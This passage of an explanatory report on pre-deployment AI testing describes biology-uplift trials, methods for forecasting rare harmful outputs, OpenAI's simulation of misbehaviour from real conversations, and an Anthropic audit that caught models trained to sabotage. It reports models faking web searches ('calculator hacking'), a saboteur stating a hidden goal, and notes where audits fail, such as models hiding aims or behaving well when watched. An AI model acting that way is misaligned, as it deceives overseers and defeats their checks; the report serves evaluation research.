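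A shorter trial could have been misleading. Between weeks two and eight, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on written biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

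Developers also released new models faster than the researchers could study the old ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the organisers gave participants access to them partway through. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session and 13 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The laboratory sessions alone took longer than either the European norm of 20 business days or the US limit of 30 days, and the trial also required recruitment, ethical review and analysis.

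A trial like this is therefore more useful for calibrating quick tests than for deciding whether to release a particular model. The AI Security Institute hopes to use human studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, and then to track that level in later models with automated tests. How well the quick tests can substitute for the slow ones is still an open question. Their results seemed to differ considerably in this trial, and the gap could be narrower or wider for newer models.

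### Predicting rare failures

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. One approach is to measure the chance that a request produces a harmful answer. Testers can learn more this way than by recording a single refusal, because a model's answers vary, and a request it refuses nearly every time may still occasionally produce a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that the chance of failure for the riskiest query in a set rises in a regular way as the set grows. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a chance of 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold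 increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Testers might therefore find evidence of this risk in a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answers.

When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful to a developer trying to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. But most of these experiments measured the probability of specific harmful words or sentences, which testers can do quickly only if they have access to the model's probabilities. The researchers also assumed that future users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Criminals change their approach when one doesn't work, and the researchers did not study how accurate the forecasts would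 be in that case.

Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe copy of a model to estimate, with fewer attempts, how often the real model would answer a given request harmfully. They alter the copy's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the change. Suppose that the real model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in ten, and that each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the real model. In 500 attempts, the copy produces about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as one-thousandth of an answer, so the estimate for the real model is 0.05 harmful answers in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000. Testers who made 500 attempts with the real model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

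In the researchers' experiments, this method worked as well as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. Ordinary sampling can need many attempts to reveal harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of dangerous requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. However, testers need the model's weights to build the unsafe copy, and developers rarely give these to outsiders. The researchers also tested only small models that answered one question at a time. Nobody has shown that the method works for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

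OpenAI has tried to predict ordinary misbehaviour from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last answer with one from the new model, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Because the conversations were real, the new model classified them as tests about as rarely as it did conversations in ordinary use.

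The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half after release, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more useful for the behaviours that had changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

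The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers may be able to reduce.

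Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. The researchers repeated their work with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An outside team with enough computing power could generate 100,000 answers within a few days, so this kind of test would fit into even the shortest windows.

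Such a simulation would not help much with catastrophes. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula, the chance is about 10%. The failure might also depend on an ability that older models lacked, which users would have had no reason to ask for in the earlier conversations.

### Automating the auditor

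AI models can also take over some of people's reading and questioning. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested how far this can go. The company trained three models to sabotage its work, mixed them with two harmless models, and ran its automated audit on all five. In this audit, an AI agent puts models into hundreds of situations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from about 2,100 records.

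He got all five right and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur. This is encouraging for short windows, because an experienced person with good software found in two hours what might have taken weeks by hand. The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged suspicious behaviour by the other two in individual records, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of records. The researcher found those two by reading the highest-scoring records himself.

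The test was easy in an important way, because Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide their goal. One wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. A model that concealed its aims, or behaved well whenever it suspected an audit, would be much harder to catch. But the test was harder than a real audit in another way, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models do, so the saboteurs stood out less. Treutlein and colleagues used an audit that the company had developed over several releases. An outside team building one from scratch would need much longer than two hours.

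### Claims that testers can support

The table below applies these limits to the main kinds of claim. It assumes a team with tests ready, enough computing power and good access to a nearly final model. A team with poor access could establish less. Four weeks means 20 working days, and the failure rates assume that the team completes 200 independent runs a day and sees no failures. The other entries are judgements based on the cases from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

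| Claim | After three days | After four weeks | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | Yes, if an existing test brings it out and someone checks for cheating | Also for abilities that need new prompts or tools | Also for many abilities that need new tests or long tasks |
| The model can't do it | No, only that it did no better than an earlier model on the same tests | A cautious upper limit, if the model is similar to a familiar one | A better-supported limit, though users may still find new methods |
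| A known kind of failure is rare | Below 0.5% | Below 0.075% | Below 0.012% |
| Someone can break a safeguard | Often, with one success as proof | Yes, with time to retest some repairs | Yes, with several rounds of repair and retesting |
| A safeguard will resist skilled attackers | No | Only that it withstood a stated number of hours | The same, for many more hours and more kinds of attack |
| The model is well aligned | No, though testers can measure changes from earlier models | Weak evidence, unless it fails to recognize the tests | Stronger evidence if testers can also study real use and the model's internals, but no proof |
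| The model gives novices little help in a laboratory | No | No, only how it performs on written tasks | A rough estimate, if the laboratory and participants were ready in advance |
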